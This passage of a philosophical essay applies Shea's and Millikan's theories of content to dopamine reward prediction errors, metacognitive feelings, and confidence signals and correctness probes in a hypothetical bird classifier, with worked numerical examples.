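Nearly everything carries a lot of exploitable information, so Shea needs a way to select from it. The *unmediated explanatory information* (UE information) carried by a set of components is the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through the algorithm the components implement. Such an explanation covers how the outcomes were stabilised, how the system produces them across different inputs and conditions, or both.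 A correlation with a condition C plays a mediated role if the explanation must also mention a correlation between C and another condition C′. A component of such a system represents C if it carries UE information about C. Shea offers this as a sufficient condition for content and allows for others.

Suppose light falls on the workbench from one end, so that *r* also correlates with brightness. Brightness could help explain how the robot reaches the power source, but only if we add that brightness varies with position. An explanation in terms of position needs no such addition, so *r* represents position.

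Shea proposes a practical, evidential test. For each correlation between a component and some natural property of the environment, the test asks how the system's chances of success would change if the correlation were stronger or weaker and everything else stayed fixed. The correlation whose strengthening helps most, and whose weakening harms most, is a good candidate for UE information. If *r* matched the robot's position 100% of the time instead of 95%, the robot would reach the power source more often. A better match with brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position. Shea stresses that the test is fallible, and that explanation, not the test, determines content.

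### Which correlation explains the gate's score

Correctness, familiarity and stability all correlate with "high", so any of them could be part of an explanation of why the gate does well. An explanation based on familiarity would be that "high" usually goes with familiar birds, the classifier usually names familiar birds correctly, and each correct name earns a point. Familiarity has only a mediated role here because the explanation depends on a further correlation, between familiarity and correctness, and the same is true of stability. An explanation based on correctness would be that "high" usually goes with correct names, and correct names earn points, so it needs no further correlation.

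The evidential test supports this. The original figures don't include the number of familiar birds the classifier named correctly, but they imply it was between 700 and 740 out of 800. For stable states, the number was between 710 and 730 out of 800. We can therefore calculate what the gate would score if "high" matched each property perfectly.

| Property | Share of all cases | Share of "high" cases | Score with a perfect match |
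|---|---|---|---|
| Name is correct | 76% | 90% | 760 |
| Bird is familiar | 80% | 97.5% | 500 to 620 |
| Internal state is stable | 80% | 98.75% | 530 to 590 |

If "high" matched correctness perfectly, the score would rise from 560 to 760, whereas a perfect match with familiarity would raise it by at most 60 points and might lower it by 60. Weakening the correlations also affects the score unequally. If the gate still released 800 names but "high" had nothing to do with correctness, about 608 of them would be correct and 192 wrong, and the score would fall to 224. If "high" had nothing to do with familiarity but the gate still released 720 correct names and 80 wrong ones, the score would stay at 560.

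Correctness is a single relation, that the name matches the bird, and the scoring applies it in the same way to every species. It might seem not to be a natural property because it can also be written as a long disjunction (the name is "heron" and the bird is a heron, or the name is "crane" and the bird is a crane, and so on), and Shea excludes artificial disjunctions from the test because they make poor causes. Since names are themselves representations, a signal about their correctness would be a metarepresentation.

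### Changing how the signal is computed

The verdict would be the same if the engineers computed "high" purely from how closely a photograph resembles the original collection, as long as this one signal is all that lies between the photograph and the gate. Shea treats the philosophers' standard case of the frog in the same way. Certain cells in the frog's eye respond to small dark things, but frogs benefited from the flies' nutrients, not their darkness. In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea therefore assigns the simplified frog's signal a content such as "fly" or "nutritious flying object". By the same reasoning, "high" would still mean that the name is correct, and the misnamed heron would still be an error.

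The verdict changes if the engineers use two signals instead of one. Suppose one value records how familiar the bird looks, a second records how clearly the picture favours the best name over the runner-up, and the gate releases a name only if both are high. The heron looks familiar but could easily be a crane, so the gate withholds the name. To explain this success, we have to mention that the first value correlates with familiarity and the second with the lack of a close rival. If we said only that both correlate with correctness, we couldn't explain why the gate needs two values. On Shea's theory, the first value therefore represents familiarity, and its high value for the heron would be accurate even if the engineers displayed it to users as the classifier's "confidence".

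The ALCOVE network illustrates the same principle. In the layer between its input and output, each unit becomes active for one particular object. A unit's activity correlates most strongly with the pattern of input, less strongly with the individual object, and least strongly with the object's category. Shea holds that the unit represents the individual object, because the network works by first recognising the object and then assigning it to a category. The evidential test does not settle whether the unit represents the object or the category, because a better match with either would help equally, so the choice has to rest on the explanation of how the network succeeds.

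In practice, Shea's theory differs most from Millikan's in how it assigns content to successive stages of processing. Shea argues that her approach suits signals with a single stage between a producer and a consumer, but has difficulty explaining why successive stages represent different things. If the gate consumes both values, it needs the two together to give a correct name, and it isn't obvious how to divide that need between them.

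### Instructions, descriptions and second uses

Like Millikan, Shea separates descriptive from directive content, but he does so by looking at the correlation that explains success. The robot's *r* is descriptive because it reflects position, while *a* can be directive because it brings about the velocity it correlates with. A system can't have only directive contents, because it could then never respond to its inputs and so couldn't have robust outcomes.

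"High" reflects correctness and causes release, and both correlations help explain the gate's score. The signal therefore has both descriptive and directive content on Shea's theory, as it did on Millikan's. When the gate's penalty changes, the signal is again closer to purely descriptive, because Shea holds that a signal's content is more descriptive when the signal isn't tied to any one response.

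One component can also serve two purposes. When a chicken sees a predator, its call warns other chickens and lets the predator know that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that drives the animal forward also switches off a balancing reflex that would otherwise interfere. On one reading, the signal means "move forward" to the muscles and "I am moving forward" to the balancing mechanism.

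However, a second use doesn't always add a second content. People use one region of the brain to register how many things they perceive, whether tones, flashes or objects. Shea argues that the region's activity represents number in every case, and that a separate signal indicates what kind of thing is being counted. This better explains how people can compare a number of tones with a number of dots.

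No single content explains the success of both the gate and the router at the nature reserve as well as two separate contents do. If "high" meant "correct" for both, explaining why the router sends the right birds to the ornithologist would require the further fact that correctly named birds are mostly familiar. If it meant "familiar" for both, explaining the gate's success would require the further fact that familiar birds are mostly named correctly. The signal therefore has two contents on Shea's theory, as it does on Millikan's, but it can acquire the content "familiar" sooner on Shea's, because the engineers' design gives the router a task function once the router works robustly.

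### Whose interests choose the explanation?

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, accepts that all these correlations are objective but objects that there are too many of them. The frog's cells fire in response to flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. In the frog's normal surroundings these are the same things, so the frog exploits each correlation as much as the others. An explanation in terms of nutrition is simpler only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. Egan concludes that the difference between mediated and unmediated explanations reflects theorists' preference for simple, transparent explanations, so a theory meant to avoid relying on anyone's interests can't use it to help determine what a state represents.

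Shea answers that he is asking what caused the behaviour to become stable, which doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to explain it. An object tips the scales because of its mass, even though its volume usually correlates with its mass. In his example, a rat has learned a route to food from one place in a maze, where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. A cell in the rat's brain fires at that place, so its firing also correlates with the dot. Setting off in that direction led to food because of where the rat was, and the dot made no difference. Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains, for instance between "fly" and "nutritious flying object", but thinks no reasonable view would include blackness among the causes of the frog's survival.

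The bird classifier is an easier case for Shea than the frog because we can inspect the scoring procedure, which compares the name with the answer key and never uses familiarity. But Egan is right that which correlate is unmediated depends on what counts as the task. If the designers had wanted a gate that releases names only for familiar birds, familiarity would be the unmediated correlate, even with the same classifier and photographs. Interests do affect content here, but they are the designers' interests, and they would affect it even if no theorist tried to explain the system.

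Egan also argues that we could leave representation out altogether, because explanations of behaviour need the internal states and their correlations, while talk of content is a convenient gloss on these. Shea replies that correlations can explain how a system produces an outcome without explaining why that outcome counts as a success. For the classifier, this is the difference between reporting that "high" went with a wrong name 80 times and reporting that "high" was in error 80 times.

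### Does the theory need success?

Rupert (2021), in a commentary also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, doubts the idea of success. He thinks cognitive science tries to explain why people's behaviour departs from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the things measured are unrelated. For instance, what people write after reading a page is related to what was on the page, and psychologists want to know how, whether or not people answered well. Some behaviour has no obvious standard of success. People who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture, and it is hard to say what they have succeeded or failed at. Rupert adds that the brain is so noisy, and its parts combine in such changeable ways, that it may often not be computing any definite function.

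He suggests treating a state's history of learning, selection and causal contact as a set of statistical variables, and asking how much of the variation in behaviour each accounts for. A crude version for the classifier would look at which names the gate releases. Stability accounts for about 88% of the variation, familiarity for 77% and correctness for 43% (the squares of the correlations). These figures help predict what the gate will do, but they give no reason to call the release of the heron's name a mistake.

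Shea, in a later reply about *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees that cognitive science explains much more than success. He asks a narrower question about which behaviour a correct representation can explain as a success and a misrepresentation can explain as a failure. He proposes that it is behaviour that performs, or fails to perform, a task function. Success in this sense need not be good, since accurate representations can help someone stab a person in the heart as well as catch a falling child. Shea also points out that every science studies how things vary together, so a theory based only on this would not show what is special about representation.

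Rupert's doubt matters little where there is an explicit score, as with the gate. It is more serious for a signal that nobody has connected to any outcome, because there is then no success to explain, and so under Shea's theory the signal gets no content from this source.

### Probability as content or as manner

Steven Gross has applied the theory to a dispute about whether the brain's perceptual states represent probabilities or are merely sensitive to them. Shea reports that Gross thinks the theory supports the view that they do represent probabilities, but leaves open two possibilities. The probability could be part of the content, as in "there is an 85% chance of rain". Or the content could be "it will rain", and the probability could be part of how the system represents that content, much as a person may hold a belief more or less firmly.

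Suppose that, while an animal was learning, one of its internal states occurred when objects were moving at an average of 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10. On Shea's theory, if this spread of speeds helps explain why the animal's actions earned rewards, the state represents that distribution. If the environment then changes so that the state occurs at an average speed of 95, with a standard deviation of 15, the animal's actions will go wrong more often. Under the test Shea proposes, probability belongs to the content if the match between the represented probabilities and the world systematically explains success and failure, and otherwise to the manner. He is not certain that the distinction will hold up for simple systems, and thinks the question may sometimes have no definite answer.

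Shea's test can be applied to a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability, such as the one used by the gate whose penalty for a wrong name, *k*, varies between tasks. If names marked 0.85 are correct with frequency *p*, each one the gate releases earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. With a penalty of 4, the average is a gain of 0.25 points when *p* is 0.85. If a new camera lowers *p* to 0.70 while the signal stays at 0.85, the average becomes a loss of 0.5 points. This drop of 0.75 points equals the mismatch of 0.15 multiplied by 1 + *k*. The size of the mismatch explains the size of the drop, so by Shea's test the probability is part of the content.

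This also helps with choosing the group of cases that fixes the probability, which was a problem for "probably correct" on Millikan's theory. On Shea's account, that group is the set of occasions on which the gate's success became established. The content then stays the same when the new camera arrives, and the signal can be wrong about the new camera's photographs.

The result is different for a gate that releases the 800 names with the highest values out of every 1,000. Halving all the values would make them wrong as probabilities, but the gate would release the same names and earn the same score. Since its success depends only on the order of the values, their match with the actual frequencies doesn't explain it. The signal therefore fails Shea's test for probabilistic content, even if its values lie between 0 and 1 and happen to be perfectly calibrated.

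The original two-valued signal lies between these cases. If the share of correct names among those marked "high" fell from 90% to 70%, the gate would earn less. A mismatch in probability would explain the loss, but if "high" means "correct", so would the simpler fact that it was now false more often. The test doesn't favour either reading for this signal.

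## Dopamine prediction errors and signals about other representations

If a "high" confidence signal means that a name is correct, the signal is about another representation. Philosophers disagree about whether such simple signals can be about other representations. Much of the argument concerns the brain's reward prediction error, which, like a confidence signal, is a single number that affects how a system treats one of its own estimates.

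### The reward prediction error

An animal that repeats an action can keep an estimate, *V*, of the average reward the action brings. When a reward *r* arrives, the reward prediction error is *δ* = *r* − *V*. The animal then changes its estimate by a fraction of the error, so the new estimate is *V* + *αδ*. Starkweather and Uchida explain that *α* is a constant between 0 and 1 that reflects how fast the animal learns.

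Suppose an animal expects 0.6 units of juice, receives 1, and has a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 0.4, so the estimate rises by 0.04 to 0.64. If the animal then receives another unit, the error is 0.36 and the estimate rises to 0.676. If no juice had come the first time, the error would have been −0.6 and the estimate would have fallen to 0.54.

A prediction error can occur even when the estimate is correct. If an action yields 1 unit of reward on 60% of attempts and nothing on the rest, the average reward is 0.6, yet an estimate of 0.6 produces an error of either +0.4 or −0.6 on every attempt. Over many attempts these errors cancel out, and the estimate stays close to 0.6.

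Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal like this by recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. The monkeys had learned that a light or sound came about a second before a squirt of juice. When juice came without the cue, the neurons fired in a burst. When the cue came first, they fired at the cue and didn't react to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. LibreTexts' *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* treats this dip as a negative prediction error, since the animal expected a reward and got none. A signal of pleasure, or of reward as such, would have followed the juice whether or not the monkey expected it.

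Neuroscientists still argue about how much of dopamine's activity prediction errors explain. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, some think newer findings only require adjustments to the theory. Others, including Erin Calipari of Vanderbilt University, suggest that dopamine may signal salience or novelty instead, though Calipari accepts the original data. If dopamine does signal salience or novelty instead, the philosophical argument about prediction errors still applies to *δ* in the learning rule, and to any brain signal that plays the same role, but perhaps not to dopamine.

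### Shea's argument

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, which appeared in print in 2014, argues that the error signal is a representation of what another representation represents. He relies on a sufficient condition. A state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition, or its satisfaction condition, concerns the content of another representation. (A satisfaction condition is what has to happen for an instruction to be carried out.)

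To be a metarepresentation, a state must be about another representation's content, not just about some other property of it. The remark that a price tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is about a representation but not its content, whereas the remark that the price is higher than last week's is about the content. By this standard, a signal that the bird classifier's internal state is stable wouldn't be a metarepresentation, because stability, like the way the tag was printed, is a property of the representation and not of what it represents.

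In the learning rule, the estimate *V* represents the average reward for an action. The signal *δ* is correct if the current reward differs from the reward that *V* represents by the amount *δ* indicates, so its correctness condition concerns the content of *V*. The signal also causes the system to revise *V* up or down in proportion to *δ*. Shea therefore gives it both descriptive and directive content, like the hen's food call in Millikan's theory. The animal doesn't need a concept of a representation for the signal to have this content, just as a bee doesn't need a concept of nectar to represent it.

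On Shea's account, the error signal's descriptive content is that the estimate differs from the current reward, which is weaker than the claim that the estimate is wrong. In the example where an action is rewarded 60% of the time, a perfectly trained animal's estimate is exactly right as an average, but an error signal of +0.4 is still correct with Shea's content. If the signal meant "the estimate is too low", it would be false every time it occurred in that animal.

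The dopamine signal can't simply represent how much juice has arrived, since the neurons didn't react to juice that the monkey expected. But someone who resists Shea's conclusion could still hold that the signal is only about reward, and represents that this reward was better than average for the action. That is equivalent to Shea's content when the estimate is accurate, so the test is a case where the estimate is wrong. Suppose the true average is 0.9, the estimate is 0.6, and a reward of 0.8 arrives. The error is +0.2, and the estimate rises to 0.62, closer to the true average. On Shea's reading, the signal was true because the reward exceeded the estimate, and its truth explains the improvement. If the signal meant "better than average", it was false, and the estimate improved by luck.

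All the occasions on which *δ* is +0.2 share a relation between the reward and whatever *V* represented at the time, and the learning rule works because it uses this relation. The signal is +0.2 when the animal expects 0.6 and receives 0.8, and also when it expects 0.3 and receives 0.5. No amount of juice, and no comparison with a fixed amount, is common to all these occasions. Reading the signal as "0.2 more than 0.6", where 0.6 is just an amount of juice, therefore doesn't fit them all.

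The directive half of Shea's claim is easier to doubt. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state that directs what a system does is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract fails this test, so Ward calls it a mere trigger. In the simple learning rule, *δ*'s only effect is to change *V* by *αδ*, so it also looks more like a trigger than an instruction. This wouldn't affect its descriptive content, which is enough to meet Shea's condition.

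### Carruthers and Proust on feeling unsure

Shea's paper also discusses Peter Carruthers and Joëlle Proust, two philosophers who explain metacognitive feelings, such as feeling unsure, without metarepresentation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann 2024) describes an experiment by Kiani and Shadlen that illustrates the issue. Monkeys watched moving dots and reported their overall direction by looking left or right. They got juice only if the report was correct. They could instead choose a "sure target", which always gave about 80% as much juice as a correct report, so reporting a direction was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above about 80%. The monkeys chose the sure target more often as the task became harder.

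On Carruthers's deflationary view, the monkeys only needed states about the world and their options, so we need not conclude that they knew they were unsure. A monkey that weakly expects juice from looking left, and just as weakly from looking right, will feel uneasy about both. This unease is about the two risky actions, much like fear of a narrow ledge, and not about the monkey's own perception of the dots.

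Proust agrees that animals don't need to represent their mental states as mental states. But Proust (2019) argues that they can still reliably monitor their own cognitive activity, an ability she calls procedural metacognition. On this view, the monkey's feeling tracks how well its attempt to work out the direction is going, and helps it decide whether to continue. In an online discussion titled *How does metacognition work?*, Proust described her view as strongly incompatible with Carruthers's theory of how people know their own minds.

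Shea's condition offers another approach to the dispute because it doesn't require an animal to have the concept of a mental state. We only have to ask whether the feeling's correctness depends on the content of another representation. For the monkeys, Carruthers's answer is hard to refute. The sure target was the better choice whenever the chance of juice from the other targets was below 80%, so a state that represented this chance would have been enough to guide the choice. A similar answer fails for prediction errors because the signal's function is to revise a stored estimate, and the size of a useful revision depends on what that estimate represents.

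### Are prediction errors evaluations?

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, accepts that prediction errors have content but denies that they are representations. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a prediction error is supposed to register a mismatch between two other things. Figdor therefore calls a prediction error an evaluation, with a content roughly like "discrepancy of this size in this direction", and argues that we shouldn't count discrepancies among the things that mental states represent.

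Figdor also argues that a model can be false and still make good predictions, so an error signal only has to improve the model's predictions. Figdor adds that if the signal were a representation, its content should pass along the chain, as it does when someone photocopies a photocopy. The signal would have to match the world, and the model that receives it would have to match the signal, but prediction errors don't work that way.

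Evaluations can still be mistaken. If the real difference is 0.4, Figdor calls a signal of 0.3 an optimistic misevaluation, because it understates the difference, and a signal of 0.5 a pessimistic one. Figdor thinks such mistakes differ from falsehood because they come in degrees and have a direction.

But a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is also wrong by a certain amount and in a certain direction, and it still represents the temperature. Representing a difference between two quantities doesn't require a further object either. We can represent that one child is 10 centimetres taller than another without believing in anything besides the children and their heights. The photocopying argument depends on the assumption that a representation must pass on its own content, but on Millikan's and Shea's theories consumers can use a signal in any way that helps. Figdor is right that a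 prediction error differs from a belief about the world. However, if an evaluation is correct only when it matches the gap between a prediction and an input, its correctness condition concerns the prediction's content, which is all Shea's condition requires.

### Prediction errors on Millikan's theory

Pain and Mann reach a similar conclusion using Millikan's theory. They discuss predictive processing, the theory that the brain contains a hierarchy of models, each predicting the activity of the model below it. When a prediction fails, the lower model sends an error signal up to the higher one. The lower model is then the signal's producer and the higher model its consumer.

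The higher model's proper function is to keep prediction errors small over the long term. It does this by revising its expectations when it receives an error signal, and these revisions help if the signal matches the difference between the prediction and the input. On Millikan's theory, the signal describes this difference, and its directive content is to prevent similar errors by revising the model or acting on the world.

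Pain and Mann note two differences from Shea's case. First, researchers have recorded dopamine signals but don't yet know whether the brain contains a hierarchy of this sort. Second, the dopamine error concerns a stored estimate of a single quantity, while a model in the hierarchy can make many kinds of prediction. An error signal in the hierarchy is therefore about the particular prediction that failed, not the model that made it.

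Pain and Mann think that a model needs error signals to stay accurate but doesn't get its content from them. On their view, models get their content by resembling the causes and probabilities in the world, perhaps starting from a rough innate structure. This is their reply to the objection that it is circular for a model to depend on signals about its own predictions, since a metarepresentation needs something to be about and the first-order representation should therefore come first.

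Pain and Mann are less convincing when they apply their account to an example, in which someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. They assign the content "there is a sinister figure" to both the predictions and the prediction errors. But that content is about the bedroom, and by their own general account an error signal should represent how far a prediction differed from the input, whatever the prediction was about.

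### Why correlation isn't enough

Millikan's and Shea's theories both consider what a signal does for the system that uses it. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that theories based on correlation alone can't distinguish a signal about a representation from one that a representation merely causes. Their main target is a theory by Marius Usher. On their version of it, a state R represents S if two things are true:

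- S makes R more likely than anything else does.
- R makes S more likely than any other representation does.

Suppose a red ball rolls past. One state in the visual system represents its colour and another its motion, and together they cause a third state, which represents a moving red object. If the ball (X) affects the third state (Z) only through the first two together (Y), then X, Y and Z form a Markov chain. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then implies that I(X; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The third state therefore carries at least as much information about the first two as it does about the ball.

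If a moving red ball activates the early pair 90% of the time, and the pair activates the later state 95% of the time, then the ball activates the later state 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, assuming there is no other route. The early pair therefore makes the later state more likely than the ball does, which meets the first condition. If no other state is a better sign of the early pair, the second condition is met too. An ordinary perception of a ball would then represent the two brain states in the early pair instead of the ball.

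One possible reply is that the early states vary with the lighting while the later state stays the same, so no early state correlates with the later one as well as the ball does. Sebastián and Artiga answer that we can combine the early states into a single condition, such as "the early pair for sunlight, or the one for shade, or the one for lamplight", which again correlates at least as well as the ball. Chris Eliasmith tried to solve the problem by excluding causes that belong to the same computation as the state they cause. But this would also rule out genuine metarepresentations. A prediction error could never be about the estimate the brain used to compute it.

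Sebastián and Artiga also argue that a real metarepresentation can be classified as a representation of the world. Let R represent red things, and let M represent that R is active. M may have a stricter threshold, so that only strong activity in R produces M. In their example, the probability connecting R with red objects is 0.6, while M requires a probability of 0.8. This is supposed to make M a better sign of a red object than R is.

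They state both figures as the probability of the brain's activity given a red object, but strong activity in R can't be more common than activity in R. The example works if we reverse the probabilities and ask how likely a red object is given the activity. Suppose R is active 100 times, 60 of them in front of a red object, and M occurs on 50 of those occasions, 40 of them in front of a red object. A red object is then present 60% of the time when R is active and 80% of the time when M occurs. Because the probability is higher given M, the second condition supports "red object" as the content of M.

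Normally the first condition would still favour R, since R directly causes M. It may not if M has another cause, which Sebastián and Artiga call a deviant path. Suppose R misses 40 of 100 red objects, and a smell that often accompanies red objects triggers M for 30 of those 40. M now occurs for 70 of the 100 red objects, but still for only 50 of the 100 activations of R. Because the smell happens to accompany red objects, M matches them better than it matches R, which it was supposed to be about.

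Millikan accepted a surprising content for the kimu, the invented animals that climb toward red things and so avoid predators. Sebastián and Artiga think such a content is much harder to accept here, because a state about red objects and a state about one's own perception explain very different behaviour. The first can explain why someone picks a ripe fruit, and the second can explain why they look again.

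The natural remedy is to add functions, so that M is about R because its function is to indicate R. Sebastián and Artiga doubt that this solves the problem so easily, because we can still ask why M has the function of indicating R and not red objects, which is the original question again. If a theory specifies functions precisely enough to answer it, they suspect that correlation will no longer help explain what M is about.

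This is a fair warning about theories that simply assign a signal the function of indicating something. Shea's theory is more useful for dopamine because it focuses on how a signal contributes to a task function. The system learns accurate estimates by adding a fraction of *δ* to *V*, which works because *δ* matches the difference between *V* and the reward. Correlation is still necessary, since learning would fail if *δ* varied at random, but the use of *δ* to revise *V* shows which correlation matters.

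### Carruthers's theory of consciousness

If content depends on use, a new consumer might give an old state a new content. Carruthers used this idea in the theory of consciousness in his book *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000). He proposed that human perceptual states are available to a mechanism for thinking about minds, which can form judgments such as "that looks red to me". He combined this with consumer semantics, the view that a state's content depends partly on what its consumers can do with it. On his account, a perception of red therefore has the higher-order content "looks red" as well as the content "red", and the higher-order content makes the perception conscious. If an animal had the same visual system but no mechanism for thinking about minds, its perception would have only the content "red".

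The main objection is that being available to a consumer isn't enough to make a perception conscious. We don't form thoughts about most of our perceptions, so on this theory they are conscious only because we could. David Rosenthal, who thinks a state is conscious only if we are actually aware of being in it, objects that a disposition to think about something doesn't make us aware of it. Carruthers could reply that a state's content can depend on what its consumers are disposed to do, even when they aren't doing it. But this makes higher-order content very easy to acquire. Millikan's theory also requires the consumer to have the right history.

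The theory also has trouble accounting for error. If a perception of red represents that something looks red, this part of its content is true whenever the perception occurs, even in a hallucination. Similarly, the fuel gauge could never be wrong if it represented the current in its own wire. Carruthers later gave up the theory for a different account of consciousness.

### What would make a confidence signal about reliability?

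Unlike a prediction error, a confidence signal normally arrives before the outcome is known, and it doesn't show in which direction an estimate is wrong. Its consumer can use it to decide how much to rely on the estimate, but not to correct the estimate directly. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024) connect the two signals in *Metacognitive feelings*, proposing that feelings such as confidence arise when bodily changes serve as cues for predicting how errors in a mental process will develop. Even if the brain produces the feeling this way, the feeling's content depends on what it is used for.

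Some uses fit both "that representation is unreliable" and "the world is uncertain". Figdor describes how a system may give an error signal less weight when the signal is likely to be noisy, for instance in poor visual conditions. With an error of 0.4, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the change in the estimate from 0.04 to 0.02. This makes equal sense whether the animal can't measure the juice accurately or the amount of juice really varies a lot. The monkeys' sure target was similar, because it was the better choice whenever the others were too risky, whatever made them risky.

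The two contents would justify different behaviour when a consumer can rely less on one particular representation. For example, the robot estimates its position from both a camera and a count of wheel turns. If the camera gives 10 metres, the wheel count gives 12 and both are equally reliable, the best estimate is 11. But a signal might indicate that the variance of the camera's errors is four times that of the wheel count's. If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, the robot should then give the camera a weight of 0.2 and the wheel count 0.8, for an estimate of 11.6 metres. This adjustment helps because the camera's estimate in particular is unreliable. If the robot were instead among people who moved unpredictably, it would have a reason to slow down, but no reason to give the wheel count more weight than the camera.

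The signal can mean "that representation is unreliable" only if the consumer responds by relying less on that representation, for example by giving more weight to another source or by checking it again. This response must also have worked because the representation was more likely to be wrong on those occasions. Its unreliability would then be the condition the consumer needed, on Millikan's theory, and would directly explain the system's success, on Shea's. If the consumer only slows down or chooses a safer action, "the world is uncertain" can explain its success equally well, without mentioning another representation.

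Unlike either of these, the bird classifier's gate responds to "low" by withholding the name. Withholding a wrong name saves points, whether the classifier is bad at recognising herons or the photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify the bird. "Low" can therefore mean that the name is wrong without meaning that the classifier is unreliable. Suppose the engineers add a consumer that responds to "low" by getting a name from a second classifier, and keep it because the second classifier is often right when the first is wrong. For that consumer, "low" could mean that the first classifier is unreliable on this photograph, because a second classifier doesn't help when the photograph is too blurred.

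## Correctness probes that no other part of the system reads

The bird classifier's second output had no consumer until its designers added a gate. Many real confidence signals never have one. For example, researchers freeze a network's weights and train a probe on its internal activations to predict whether its answers are correct. The probe has a training target, and its output correlates with many things, but deleting it would not change the network's answers. Such a probe therefore shows how much of a signal's content a training target can determine when no other part of the system uses the signal.

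### What squared error fixes

Suppose the designers replace "high" and "low" with a number *q* between 0 and 1. They penalise the squared difference between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct name and 0 for a wrong one. The probe receives only the activations, so it must give the same *q* to all photographs that produce the same activations. If a share *η* of those photographs have correct names, the average penalty is

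*η*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *η*)*q*² = (*q* − *η*)² + *η*(1 − *η*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* = *η*. The best output is therefore the probability that the name is correct, given the activations. If the activations distinguish only between the 800 photographs previously marked "high" and the 200 marked "low", the best outputs are 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 for the second.

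This derivation does not depend on which feature separates the two groups. If the activations separated familiar birds from novel ones instead, the earlier figures imply that the best output would be between 0.875 and 0.925 for familiar birds and between 0.1 and 0.3 for novel ones. If they separated stable states from unstable ones, the best output would be about 0.9 for stable states and between 0.15 and 0.25 for unstable ones. Training pushes the output of each probe toward the probability of correctness, but each probe uses a different feature.

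The choice of loss also matters. If the designers' original loss penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, "high" is the better output whenever *η* is above one half, whether the name is 51% or 99% likely to be correct.

The choice of label also affects what the best output is. Suppose a classifier labels some blurred photographs "heron", and for each one, three of five ornithologists say heron and two say crane. The best output for these photographs is 1 if the correct name is the one the majority chose, but 0.6 if it is the one a randomly chosen ornithologist would give. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) makes this point about methods that adjust a classifier's confidence using majority votes. When experts disagree, more data brings these methods closer to the wrong quantity.

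### Why training can't easily reward reports of ignorance

An output of 0.5 could mean that the classifier has processed many birds of a species and gets half of them right. It could also mean that the classifier has never processed a bird like this one, so there is no good basis for any estimate. Engineers call the second kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. One way to express it is to output a distribution over possible probabilities, which is narrow when there is a lot of evidence and wide when there is little.

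Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, concluded that there seems to be no loss that makes an honest distribution of this kind the best report, in the way squared error does for a single probability. Their definitions already show the difficulty. One forecaster might be certain that the probability of a correct name is 0.5, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Both expect a correct name half the time. If the penalty depends only on the report and on whether the name was correct, any given report has the same expected penalty for both, so no loss can make a different report the single best one for each.

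An earlier paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), had shown more narrowly that the losses then in use encouraged systems to report more or less confidence than they should, and that the reported uncertainty didn't shrink as the training data grew. Forecasts stated as a range, such as "between 40% and 80%", have a similar problem. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reports several proofs that no continuous scoring rule can make honest ranges score strictly best while also ensuring calibration and ruling out forecasts that another forecast would always beat.

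*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) replies that the result of Bengs and colleagues applies only to losses that compare a report with outcomes. Engineers can construct a target distribution separately and train a model to reproduce it. They might, for example, train twenty classifiers on different samples of photographs and record how much their estimates vary. The model then minimizes its loss by outputting the target distribution, which the impossibility result does not rule out. But the signal now matches the spread among the twenty classifiers. If none of them was trained on photographs of cranes, they may all label a crane "heron", and the signal will indicate little ignorance.

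A probe trained on whether each answer was correct has no such extra target. Its training gives us reason to read 0.5 as an even chance that the answer is correct, but not as "the network has no idea".

### Does gradient descent give a signal a function?

The derivation shows which output is best for the loss, but not that a different output would be an error in the way a false belief is. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, a function could help to show this, and the obvious place to look for one is the probe's training.

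Networks usually learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare this with natural selection. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that improve fitness do, so a weight's function is its role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights in a chosen direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter because both processes distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal.

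They are probably right about randomness, but another difference causes more trouble for Millikan. Natural selection preserves variants that have already done something useful, whereas gradient descent calculates each change before the new weights are tried. A weight may therefore have its present value only because the program predicted it would do better. Millikan's idea of a derived function, like that of a chameleon's new skin pattern, offers a way around this. Engineers keep using gradient descent because earlier runs produced outputs that matched their targets, so a new probe can inherit the function of matching its own target from the program that made it.

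Shea can appeal to learning directly. His account includes cases where a system becomes able to reach a goal because earlier outcomes came close to it, or because doing something else had bad results. Suppose a probe outputs 0.6 for names that are nearly always correct. Training penalties push its output toward 0.9, even though it has never produced 0.9 before.

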